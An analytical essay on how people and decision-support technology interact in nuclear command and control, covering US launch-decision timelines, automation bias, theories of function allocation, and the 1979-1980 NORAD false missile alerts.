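# Human-machine systems in nuclear command and control: how people and decision-support technology shape each other

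## Nuclear command and control: what people do and what machines do

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links with which a state detects a nuclear attack, decides on a response and sends orders to its nuclear forces. The American version consists of about 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It began in the 1950s with a line of Arctic radars built to detect Soviet bombers. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) traces how separate military programmes then added missile-warning radars, satellites and mobile command posts without anyone designing the whole system. Machines handle most of the detection and calculation, and people decide what the results mean.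 In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

American officials require that nuclear forces always be able to carry out a launch order from the president, whatever damage they have suffered, and never launch by accident or without such an order. These requirements conflict because speed helps the forces carry out an order, while each extra check against an accidental or unauthorized launch takes time. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who thinks it is effectively impossible to satisfy both.

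The government classifies the strike plans, the president's guidance for them and large parts of the warning system. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, acknowledge that they had to use open sources to infer what several subsystems do. One of the more detailed public official documents is a 111-page instruction on missile warning from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command in charge of nuclear forces. STRATCOM issued it in 2011 and released it in 2018 with passages blacked out, including the method of reporting an attack if both main processing sites fail. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, cautions that newer rules may have replaced it. Published timings are therefore estimates, mostly by people outside government.

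### One warning, from satellite to silo

The best-known timings come from Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a critic of fast-launch postures. His timeline in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) begins when Russian missiles launch, a little under half an hour before their warheads would land.

Within a minute of launch, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines without any human action. They pass their data to ground stations, where, according to Saltini and colleagues, software compares the signal with preset thresholds, raises an alert if the signal exceeds them and calculates where the missiles are heading. The information goes at once to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado; STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska; and the National Military Command Center, the war room at the Pentagon (Knight-Boyle, 2025, *All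 the King's Weapons*). The satellites are best at detecting ballistic missiles. Blair expects that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines near the coast would probably reach their targets undetected.

By minute four, the warning crews at NORAD and STRATCOM have to report their confidence that an attack on North America is under way (none, medium or high), which leaves them about three minutes. In the instruction that Hayes analysed, STRATCOM divides the work into detection (telling a launch from background noise such as the aurora or solar glare), discrimination (telling a launch that threatens the United States or its allies from one that does not) and notification (passing the result to command centres). STRATCOM also acknowledges there that no setting of the system removes the chance of a false report, so officers can only trade that chance against other goals, such as speed.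 For missiles with short flights within a region, commanders accept more false reports to get faster warnings, but for an attack on North America they want warnings almost free of error. Some checks can also be relaxed in a crisis. In peacetime, an operator in the regional system must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the button twice, but in a crisis the site commander may reduce that to one.

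Human analysts consider the state of international relations, which the sensors do not record. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) counts this human judgement among the main safeguards against false alarms. Another safeguard is that officers should treat an attack as real only after two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, normally infrared satellites and radar, have detected it.

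Ground radars, the second safeguard, detect the missiles only in mid-flight, ten to fifteen minutes after launch, but in Blair's account officers contact the president between minutes four and nine. Knight-Boyle warns that a president in a hurry might order a launch before the radar data arrive. Saltini and colleagues, however, write that the American system triggers an alert only when two independent sensors have detected the threat. This two-sensor rule may apply to the final assessment and a looser rule to the first call to the president, but the public accounts do not make this clear.

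If confidence is medium or high, commanders open a conference by secure telephone or video. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that the conference normally grows from the bottom up. Advisers first try to confirm what is happening, then more senior people join, and the president joins only if the matter is still unresolved. Events rarely get that far. In the Cold War figures that Hayes reproduces, only six reached the level of a threat assessment conference. But if a massive attack seemed to be on its way, the officer in charge would probably bring in the president immediately.

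Around minute nine, the STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat, the possible responses and their consequences, mainly the number of Russian civilians who would die, and recommends a course of action. Blair allows one minute for this. Chambers and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the briefing would come by voice or video call, with fewer visual aids than a president gets in a hurricane briefing, and that the Air Force was developing a display tool to improve it.

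The president then has until about minute seventeen to decide. Computers revise the predicted targets as radar data come in. A military aide who stays near the president carries a briefcase (the "football") with a book of prepared strike options. The book once held a heavy set of war plans. After Jimmy Carter complained that nobody could choose from it quickly, planners reduced it to a list that a former aide compared to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president may also do nothing, or ask for a new plan if there is time, but in a hurry the realistic choices are the ones planners prepared beforehand. Advisers on the line speak if the president asks them to, and some may fail to connect. Chambers and colleagues observe that most advisers have had very little practice in the procedure.

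When the president wants to discuss strike options, the call becomes a formal decision conference run by an officer in the Pentagon war room. To give the order, the president reads out a code from a personal card and the war room checks it, which takes about half a minute. The code proves who is speaking. Nobody else has to agree with the order, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule it, as a separate Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority explains.

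Staff in the war room then use software to turn the decision into a coded order about half the length of a tweet, which they transmit by minute twenty. Missile crews check its codes against their own, set the targets, unlock the missiles and send the launch signal by minute twenty-two. The missiles leave their silos over the next five minutes, and the first Russian warheads begin to explode at about minute twenty-seven. People can still make mistakes in this last stretch, even though it is the most scripted part of the sequence. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly passed on a practice launch order as a real one.

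### Launch under attack

Blair's timeline describes a launch under attack, which means firing nuclear missiles after sensors have detected an attack and before its warheads arrive. The pressure to do this comes mainly from missiles in silos. Silos cannot be moved, so if the attack is real and aimed at them, the missiles inside may be destroyed within half an hour. A president could wait for the warheads to land and still retaliate with submarines and bombers, because submarines on patrol are very hard to find and bombers can leave their bases if warning comes early enough.

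That deadline leaves the president little time for judgement. On Blair's figures, authenticating, transmitting and carrying out the order takes about ten minutes, so the president must decide by minute seventeen. Detection, assessment and the briefing take up the first ten minutes, which leaves seven for the decision. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of less than ten minutes, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, estimates two or three at best. Missiles from submarines close to the American coast could arrive in about half the time, which would leave less time for every step.

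Faster computers have not obviously changed the final part of a launch under attack. The National Security Archive (2019) published documents on the history of this option, including a 1975 RAND report that estimated Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. The option entered official US war plans in the Carter and Reagan years.

Critics want to give up the option of prompt launch because of the false warnings during the Cold War. They argue that a president who had to wait for better information would find out that an alarm was false before launching. Chambers and colleagues, who studied the question for Congress at the Institute for Defense Analyses, recommended keeping the option. They write that several administrations have had a policy of not relying on prompt launch, and that a president can always choose to wait. They also argue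 that an adversary has less reason to strike first if it cannot be sure of destroying the missiles in their silos. They worry, too, that a president might hesitate over an accurate warning and lose the chance to prevent further strikes.

Chambers and colleagues' most reassuring evidence is that officers recognised every past false missile warning before it led to a presidential decision about nuclear use. That record comes from years when Washington and Moscow were not at war. The base rate of nuclear attack (how likely one was before the latest evidence came in) was very low, which gave officers reason to doubt the alarms. During a war an attack would be more likely, so the same reasoning would make a false alarm more believable, and the fighting might already have damaged the sensors that could disprove it. Chambers and colleagues think a misjudgement in the middle of a conflict is a greater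 risk than a massive launch against no threat.

Less is public about Russia's system. Saltini and colleagues describe it as comparable to the American one in age and scale, also with a single decision-maker. Like the United States, the Soviet Union became ready to launch on warning, and an older page of the National Security Archive reports that Russia had not abandoned this practice after the Cold War. The clearest known difference between the two systems is what would happen if no leader survived to give an order.

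### Detecting, advising and launching

Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, was the Soviet answer to that problem and is the usual example of automation in launching. Former Soviet officers have said that leaders would switch it on in a crisis and that it had sensors for the light, radiation, shock waves and pressure of nuclear explosions. By their account, if it then lost contact with the General Staff, it would wait between fifteen minutes and an hour for an order to halt before moving towards retaliation. Accounts of its workings differ, and Horowitz and colleagues call it only semi-automated.

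Other nuclear automation does much less than this. Machines have detected launches for decades, with little controversy, because no crew could watch the raw infrared data from the whole planet. Machines also advise people through decision-support systems, which are software that gathers, filters, ranks or interprets information for the person making a decision. In NC3, this software predicts impact points, tracks which forces are ready and sets out options with their likely results. The older programs follow if-then rules that specialists wrote by hand. Horowitz and colleagues consider these programs dependable in predictable settings and often poor in new ones. US plans to add newer kinds of AI mostly concern detection and advice. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, Johnson (2023) sees a consensus among nuclear-armed states against automatic retaliation, and some of their leaders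 have publicly pledged human control of launches.

Such pledges describe human control in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a machine cannot complete an action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, it acts without supervision, at least for a while. These terms fit particular actions better than whole systems. In the American sequence, a human is in the loop for the launch, but software raises the first alert unaided. A president in the loop could still order a strike because of false information on a screen.

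### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Horowitz and colleagues argue that a person's presence may not be enough, because the person may trust the machine too much or too little.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, or to miss what the machine has not flagged. For example, a driver might follow the satnav past a "road closed" sign. Horowitz and colleagues summarise flight-simulator experiments in which people used very good but imperfect automated aids. The participants missed problems that the aid did not flag, and followed the aid even when their training suggested that the aircraft was in danger. Johnson suggests that people defer in this way because they take the machine's answer for hard science, or because they fear the machine will outsmart them.

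Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. For example, a commuter might delete a route-planning app after one bad traffic jam and go back to guessing, even though guessing takes more time over a month. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people preferred human forecasters even after watching an algorithm do better. People also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing either make a mistake.

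In a warning centre, automation bias makes a false alarm more dangerous, while algorithm aversion could lead a crew to dismiss a real attack. Training against one may encourage the other, since officers who study only past false alarms could learn to doubt a real one. Experience on the job is a limited guide because no crew has ever seen a nuclear missile attack. Crews at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, who operate the warning satellites, typically see six to twenty missile launches in a quiet shift, according to Hayes, but nobody knows how reliably they would recognise an attack.

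## Can people and machines be treated as separate parts?

The component view assigns each task to a human or a machine and judges the reliability of each separately. To estimate how well a warning crew would cope with a real attack, engineers measure how often the software raises a false alarm, trainers measure how often an officer wrongly confirms one, and an analyst multiplies the two figures. Critics think the officer's error rate changes once the officer works with the software. They would rather study a joint system, meaning a person or crew and their machines, judged by what they do together.

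### The case for separate parts

The classic statement of the component view comes from air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) advised an American aviation board on which jobs people should keep and which they should hand to machines. They compared people and machines in eleven statements, which engineers now call the Fitts list.

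| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Routine, repetitive work |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly, then wiping it |
| Remembering a great deal for years and recalling what matters | Deduction, including calculation |
| Induction (drawing general rules from cases) | Doing many things at once |
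| Judgement | |

Some entries in the list rested on measurement. When experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then let them see their instruments, the pilots took about a second and a half to start correcting the aircraft. Fitts and colleagues admitted that other entries were closer to informed opinion, and warned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do. Machines have since gained many of the abilities in the left-hand column. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) already cited machine learning as a form of induction, and computers that beat people at recognising faces in some conditions. A defender of the component view can accept all this and update the list.

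Fitts and colleagues also described four ways to share the work: full automation, automation with a human monitor, automation that leaves critical functions to people, and human control with better data and displays. They disliked the second option because people who sit inactive for long periods get bored and sometimes fall asleep, and a controller who has not been following the traffic cannot make sensible decisions in an emergency. They recommended that machines monitor people instead, for example by making it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same block of space.

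Engineers later turned these four options into finer scales. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer acting without regard to the person. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added that a designer can choose a different level for each stage of a task: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. By this scheme, the American warning sequence is highly automated in its early stages and much less automated at the decision stage.

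De Winter and Dodou think the Fitts list has lasted because it is simple and because it predicts that engineers will automate the tasks machines do better. Even Nehemiah Jordan, one of its harshest critics, accepted in 1963 that the facts on such lists were correct, though Fitts himself had called his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962. Even if the list predicts which tasks engineers automate, it could still be a poor guide to how well people do the tasks that remain.

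Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø nuclear laboratory, took up those remaining tasks in the 1960s. *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations* (Kant, 2016) describes how he first studied equipment reliability and later included the operator. Designers cannot foresee every combination of rare faults, and backup equipment for all of them may cost too much, so a reactor needs someone who can improvise. This ability to improvise also makes operators hard to predict, and Rasmussen and a colleague called the human element "the imp of the system".

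Rasmussen classified operators' behaviour as skill-based, rule-based or knowledge-based. In a warning centre, an officer might work the console by habit (skill), follow a checklist when an alert appears (rules), and reason from scratch when a signal matches nothing in the checklist (knowledge). Rasmussen also noticed that operators adapt to routine and begin to miss steps, and he wanted equipment that would tolerate this. He still treated the operator as a component, but one whose behaviour depended on the surrounding equipment rather than one with fixed strengths and weaknesses.

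### The work that automation leaves behind

Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth published a study of British coal mining in the same year as the Fitts report. Miners had worked in small groups that did the whole job, from cutting the coal to propping up the roof, and sorted out problems among themselves. Managers then brought in conveyors and the "longwall" method, which spread about forty men over three shifts and gave each man one specialised task. Mistakes on one shift now caused problems for the next. Trist and Bamforth found stress, absence from work and a tendency to settle for low output, although the machinery worked as intended. Their work became a starting point for sociotechnical theory, which considers people, organisation and technology together as one system because each changes how the others behave.

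*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about the control rooms of industrial plants, which are closer to a missile-warning centre than a coal mine is. Bainbridge starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and therefore automates everything possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the automation and take over if it fails.

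Bainbridge thought people were badly placed both to monitor an automated system and to take over from it. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people lose concentration after about half an hour of watching a display on which very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Taking over is difficult because skills fade without use, and the operator is likely to need them when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation. A computer may also have been given the job because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. The operator then cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

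She also observed that operators running a plant by hand might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A president who must decide within minutes of a first briefing has no such time to prepare. The comparison is loose, because a president does not control a physical process and the warning crews have been on watch throughout. But the president, much like Bainbridge's operator, has to act before having time to check and think.

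Bainbridge's paper is only five pages long, and much of its argument is based on industrial experience, although experiments support the point about attention. De Winter and Dodou add that Fitts and colleagues had foreseen several of these problems, warning in 1951 that pilots who relied on an autopilot might lose their manual skills. So Bainbridge's criticism applies more to engineers who used the list mechanically than to the psychologists who wrote it.

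Erik Hollnagel and David Woods went further in 1983, arguing that engineers should stop describing the operator and the machine separately and ask whether the two together kept control of the process. Woods and Sidney Dekker later criticized what they called the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a human task without changing anything else. They argued that handing a task to a machine gives people new strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones.

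Testing a machine separately from its users can miss work that the users do. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, retell a study of operating teams who received new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, technicians had to plug in the cables, label the channels, reset the sensors and open a particular window before each operation. They did this so regularly that staff called the result the "normal" screen. Anyone who tested only the finished display would have credited the machine with the technicians' work. Hollnagel and Dekker distinguish between work as designers imagine it and work as people do it. They think systems function mostly because people adjust to cover the difference, and that training or procedures meant to eliminate all variation would also eliminate those adjustments.

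Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre, found a different problem when she filmed people using a photocopier with a built-in help system. The software could detect only a few things, such as button presses, and compared them with the designers' plan of how people would use the machine. If someone misunderstood an instruction but happened to press the expected button, the software moved to the next step, which the user took as a sign that all was well. An officer at a warning console could make the same mistake. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), Suchman argued that the line between human and machine depends on how people arrange the work, and that they could arrange it differently. She did not conclude that people and machines are the same kind of thing or contribute equally.

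### From assumptions to machines, and from machines to fears

People and technology influence each other. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, Donald MacKenzie traced how people influence technology. He found that missiles became more accurate where organisations wanted accuracy and paid for it, not simply because technology improves. The US Navy designed its first submarine missiles mainly to threaten cities, which did not require great accuracy, while people in the Air Force who wanted to destroy Soviet forces on the ground pushed for better guidance. Assumptions about the purpose of a nuclear war therefore shaped the design of the missiles.

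The hardware then affected what people feared. A government whose silos face accurate missiles has more reason to worry about a first strike and to plan for launch under attack. One country's engineering choices thus affect another's threat perception (a decision-maker's belief about whether an adversary intends and is able to attack). MacKenzie also noticed that people closely involved in producing accuracy figures tended to doubt them more than the officials who relied on them. If the same is true of warning software, the people with the best reasons to doubt it may not be on the call with the president.

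Software can also change threat perception by selecting what people see. Suppose its designers decide that unusual truck movements near missile bases signal preparation for war. The software ranks those movements first, analysts spend their time on them, and a routine exercise starts to look threatening. If the designers had given more weight to diplomatic messages, the same analysts might have been less alarmed. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, expect AI to enter decisions about war through threat assessments that leaders receive long before anyone asks them to approve an attack. They acknowledge that this forecast is speculative but point out that AI already contributes to intelligence analysis.

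Bode and Nadibaidze (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, use the term "distributed agency" for military decisions that people and AI systems make together, where agency means the ability to make choices and act. They argue that it is hard to say where the human part ends, because the machine's apparent contribution includes earlier human work by programmers, people who labelled the training data and people whose data went into it. An officer using the system cannot see this work. An officer who disagrees with the software is therefore partly disagreeing with people they cannot question.

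In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) finds that armed forces still tend to think along the lines of the Fitts list. A British defence paper from 2018 divides tasks according to what humans and machines each do best, and a US Army official has said that a formation combining the two would be more capable than the sum of its parts. Bode agrees that the combination differs from the sum of its parts, but expects new weaknesses as well as new strengths. She places human-machine arrangements on a spectrum, from those that leave more to human choice to those that leave more to the machine, and thinks time pressure and large amounts of data push towards the machine. Like Horowitz and colleagues, Bode (2026) argued at a UN meeting in June that a person's presence does not by itself guarantee human judgement.

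These arguments are mostly conceptual. They explain how a person in the loop might have little influence, but not how often this happens or how much difference it makes.

### What deference does to the numbers

The following numbers are invented to illustrate how large the difference could be. A machine raises a false alarm in 1% of its readings. An officer who judged each case independently would wrongly confirm 5% of those false alarms. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.05%, so the officer would confirm a false alarm in 5 of every 10,000 readings.

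If the officer accepts the machine's answer 90% of the time and judges independently the other 10%, the officer confirms 90% of the false alarms by deferring, plus 5% of the remaining 10%, for a total of 90.5%. False alarms then get through in 0.905% of readings, or about 90 in 10,000. That is about 18 times as many as when the officer always judges independently, although neither the machine's accuracy nor the officer's own judgement has changed.

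In general, if the machine's false-alarm rate is *f*, the officer's independent error rate is *c* and the officer defers in a share *d* of cases, the proportion of readings in which a false alarm gets through is

*f* × [*d* + (1 − *d*) × *c*].

The table uses this formula for five invented cases.

| Invented case | Machine's false alarms (*f*) | Officer defers (*d*) | Officer's own errors (*c*) | Gets past both |
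|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer judges independently | 1% | 0% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Officer usually defers | 1% | 90% | 5% | 0.905% |
| Officer usually defers, but has had better training | 1% | 90% | 1% | 0.901% |
| Officer sometimes defers | 1% | 40% | 5% | 0.43% |
| Better machine, which the officer trusts more | 0.5% | 90% | 5% | 0.45% |

Training that cuts an officer's errors from 5% to 1% also cuts the final figure to a fifth if the officer works independently. It makes almost no difference if the officer usually defers to the machine, because the officer then rarely uses the training. The last two rows illustrate the substitution myth. The new machine raises half as many false alarms, but slightly more of them get through than before because the officer trusts it more.

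Deference also has benefits. If an officer working independently would confirm 80% of the real attacks that the machine detected, one who deferred to it 90% of the time and otherwise judged independently would confirm 98%. Which is better depends on the base rate of attack and on how bad it would be to miss a real attack or to confirm a false alarm. Experiments on automation bias can measure how much people actually defer.

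An officer can also make the same error as the machine without deferring to it. If sunlight causes a false reading from the only satellite sensor and the officer has no other evidence, the officer may judge carefully and still reach the same wrong answer. The American rule about two kinds of sensor is meant to prevent this.

### Objections to the critique

A defender of the component view can fairly reply that this calculation is itself a component model with one extra number, of a kind reliability engineers have used for decades. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five levels of dependence between one human error and the next, from zero to complete. If a second person working independently would make a mistake 5% of the time, the handbook's formulas raise this to about 10% under low dependence and 52.5% under high dependence. The formulas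 were for human tasks, but an analyst could use similar ones for a person checking a machine.

This reply is good, and it rules out the claim that joint behaviour is always unpredictable. But an analyst has to watch the officer and the machine work together to find the deference figure, because testing either one alone won't reveal it. The figure may also change with the workload, the screen layout or the memory of a recent false alarm. If it is fairly stable, engineers can measure it once and keep using a slightly improved component model. If it keeps changing, they will have to test the crew and the software together in each new setting, which is more or less what Hollnagel and Woods wanted.

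Engineers also have practical reasons to treat the parts separately. A contractor needs a specification for a radar or a program, and nobody can test the whole system in a nuclear war. De Winter and Dodou complain that theories of human-machine cooperation do not give designers a clear answer about whether to automate a given function. They also quote Fitts and colleagues, who wrote that researchers usually cannot measure safety directly and have to use intermediate measures for parts of the system.

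Engineers can accept the critics' main points and still test parts separately. A radar that fails on the test bench will probably cause trouble in service too. But when a radar and a crew have each passed their own tests, the pair has still not been tested together. Trainers can test the pair by feeding simulated false alarms through the crew's usual software, though the crew may behave differently if they suspect a drill. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, proposes measuring whether the whole arrangement of people, data, models and institutions makes the battlefield easier to understand, whether it supports sound reasoning under uncertainty, and whether decisions improve through feedback. To use these measures as a test, an assessor would have to decide beforehand what result counts as a failure.

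Assigning blame for failures is a harder problem, and Lilley, in *The “Human-Machine” Schism in STS with Implications for Software Accountability*, describes a long dispute about it among scholars of technology. The sociologist Harry Collins holds that people act intentionally while machines only behave, so people should answer for failures. Bruno Latour and other actor-network theorists deny any inherent difference between the two, and tend to see a software failure as the breakdown of a network that includes technicians, salespeople, routines and regulators. The worry is that if responsibility belongs to a whole network, no one in it has to answer for the failure. Erskine and Miller fear that leaders who see AI as increasingly human will treat it as responsible for decisions and so excuse themselves.

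Bode worries about the opposite injustice, in which the last person to press a button is blamed for a process they barely influenced. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

The two worries are compatible, because explaining an error and assigning blame for it are different tasks. An inquiry could hold an officer responsible for confirming a false alarm and an official responsible for approving a display that hid the uncertainty. It would have to ask what each could have known and done. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) usefully defines a person as exercising agency over an AI system if they can understand and reasonably foresee what it does, deliberate and decide in time, and act in a way that affects its use. A president deciding whether to launch under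 attack can certainly act, but might well lack enough understanding and time.

The strongest objection to the claim that "everything interacts" is that it may be impossible to disprove. Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making*, treat nuclear decision-making as a complex system, whose properties cannot be explained by examining its components one at a time. They add that when a system holds surprises nobody could have listed beforehand, decision-makers may understand events only in retrospect. That may be true, but it makes the theory very hard to test. Whether a false alarm leads to disaster or an officer catches it in time, the outcome can be attributed to the interaction between people and machines. De Winter and Dodou similarly say that theories of human-machine cooperation are hard to compare or falsify. The objection applies much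 less to Bainbridge because she made claims that could turn out to be wrong, for example that people lose concentration after about half an hour and that unused skills fade.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

In the fairest test, researchers would measure the machine's and the officers' error rates separately, predict their combined error rate, and then run them together. A large gap between the predicted and actual rates, in a direction the critics had named beforehand, would support the critique. So would finding that a better machine did not improve the pair's performance, or that officers judged identical data differently after a change to the display. An accident in which every part met its specification, which accident theorists consider a real possibility, would be weaker evidence, because an investigator who looks for interactions afterwards can nearly always find some.

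The critique would be hard to defend if error rates measured separately for officers and software regularly predicted the error rate of the two together, or if officers reached the same judgements with and without the software. It would also be much less convincing if most failures were due to a single faulty part and replacing that part fixed them without causing new ones. If a dependence figure from one exercise correctly predicted results in quite different exercises, the critics would be right about deference but wrong that engineers need a new approach.

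Historical cases can supply only some of this evidence. Governments investigate alarms that frightened people but record much less about those that a crew dismissed in seconds, so the surviving records probably make problems between people and machines look more common than they were. Researchers can also count the routine cases in experiments, but the participants know that the attack isn't real.

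## The false missile warnings at NORAD, 1979–1980

On 9 November 1979, and again on 3 and 6 June 1980, computers at NORAD sent other American command posts false reports of a large Soviet missile attack. Records from this period are unusually useful because they include routine alarms as well as frightening ones. After the June alarms, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the warning system for the Senate Armed Services Committee and published their findings in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

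### How often officers had to judge an alarm

Four command posts watched for an attack: NORAD, Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the Pentagon war room, and a reserve war room in Maryland. SAC also ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The infrared satellites and the newest coastal radar, which looked for missiles launched from submarines, sent data directly to all four posts. Other sensors reported only to NORAD, whose computers processed the data and passed the results to the other three.

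When a reading needed checking, duty officers at the four posts held a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have added the president, but nobody had ever called one. Hart and Goldwater gave these totals:

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
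|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |

Officers held about four routine conferences a day in 1979 and twelve a day in the first half of 1980. These followed either a physical event, such as a heat source that resembled a rocket, or a change to the sensors.

Two of the four threat assessment conferences were prompted by real objects. In October 1979 a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. In March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one seemed at first to be heading for North America. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the call within a minute. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on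 Missile Warning* that the possible landing area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers ended the conference after five minutes, once they knew the missiles had come down in Kamchatka.

In the other two, the false data came from inside NORAD's own computer system. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) describes an earlier conference, also set off by false data, that ended after seven minutes when NORAD found a computer mistake at a radar station. Nobody kept a record of false messages from faulty computers or communications equipment before June 1980, but NORAD officials told Hart and Goldwater that there might be two or three a year.

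### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

The November alarm came while NORAD was still testing its new 427M computer system. Data from a simulated Soviet attack somehow entered the live warning display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to Carter in a memo, which Odom forwarded to Brzezinski (Odom, *NORAD False Alarm*, 1979).

The simulated attack appeared at NORAD, and also at SAC and the Pentagon because the computers relayed warnings automatically. According to a later posting by the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles. Brown wrote that NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. NORAD's staff could not tell immediately that the attack was false, so they began the alert procedure, and the officer in charge of the Pentagon war room called a threat assessment conference.

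Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that data directly from the sensors did not match the warning. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars showed no submarine-launched missiles. NORAD's staff began to notice the mismatch at about the same time. The test data ran for three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Brown wrote that officers conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes, whereas the Foundation counts eight minutes until NORAD gave its assessment. The two figures may refer to different decisions.

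By then ten fighters and the president's flying command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard. Accounts conflict about whether nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown told Carter that none did, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their aircraft. Brown's account was specific and written within two weeks of the event, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

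Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the story. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this account a distortion. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his investigators could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy* reports that Carter wrote on Brown's memo that this was a serious mistake and that he should have heard about it immediately. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, complained that it was impossible to tell from the memo what had happened.

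### June 1980: false numbers from a faulty chip

The next fault first appeared on 28 May 1980. For six seconds SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, while the screen in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. The display cleared before anyone raised an alert, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

The fault returned at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June and lasted much longer. The table combines Hart and Goldwater's account with *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), Brown's report to Carter.

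| Time after first false display | What the screens showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | SAC: 2 submarine missiles | SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, whose staff saw no launches |
| 18 seconds | SAC: a higher number, soon 200 | |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC: display cleared after a brief period | SAC ordered bomber and tanker crews to start engines, then to shut them down but stay aboard |
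| 6 minutes | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 12 minutes | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles, then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed | The Pentagon duty officer called a missile display conference, then a threat assessment conference |
| 32 minutes | | The threat assessment conference ended |
| 33 minutes | | SAC ended its alert |

NORAD's own screens showed no attack at any point. To test its lines to the other posts, NORAD continuously sent them a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. Investigators concluded that a faulty chip in a multiplexer, a device that prepared messages for transmission, had randomly replaced some of those zeros with twos. The data for NORAD's own screens did not pass through the multiplexer, so NORAD's officers could not see what had alarmed SAC.

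Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that all the command posts had decided within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. In testimony to the House Committee on Government Operations (*Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD's) Attack Warning Systems*, 1981), the Pentagon said the decision took two to three minutes.

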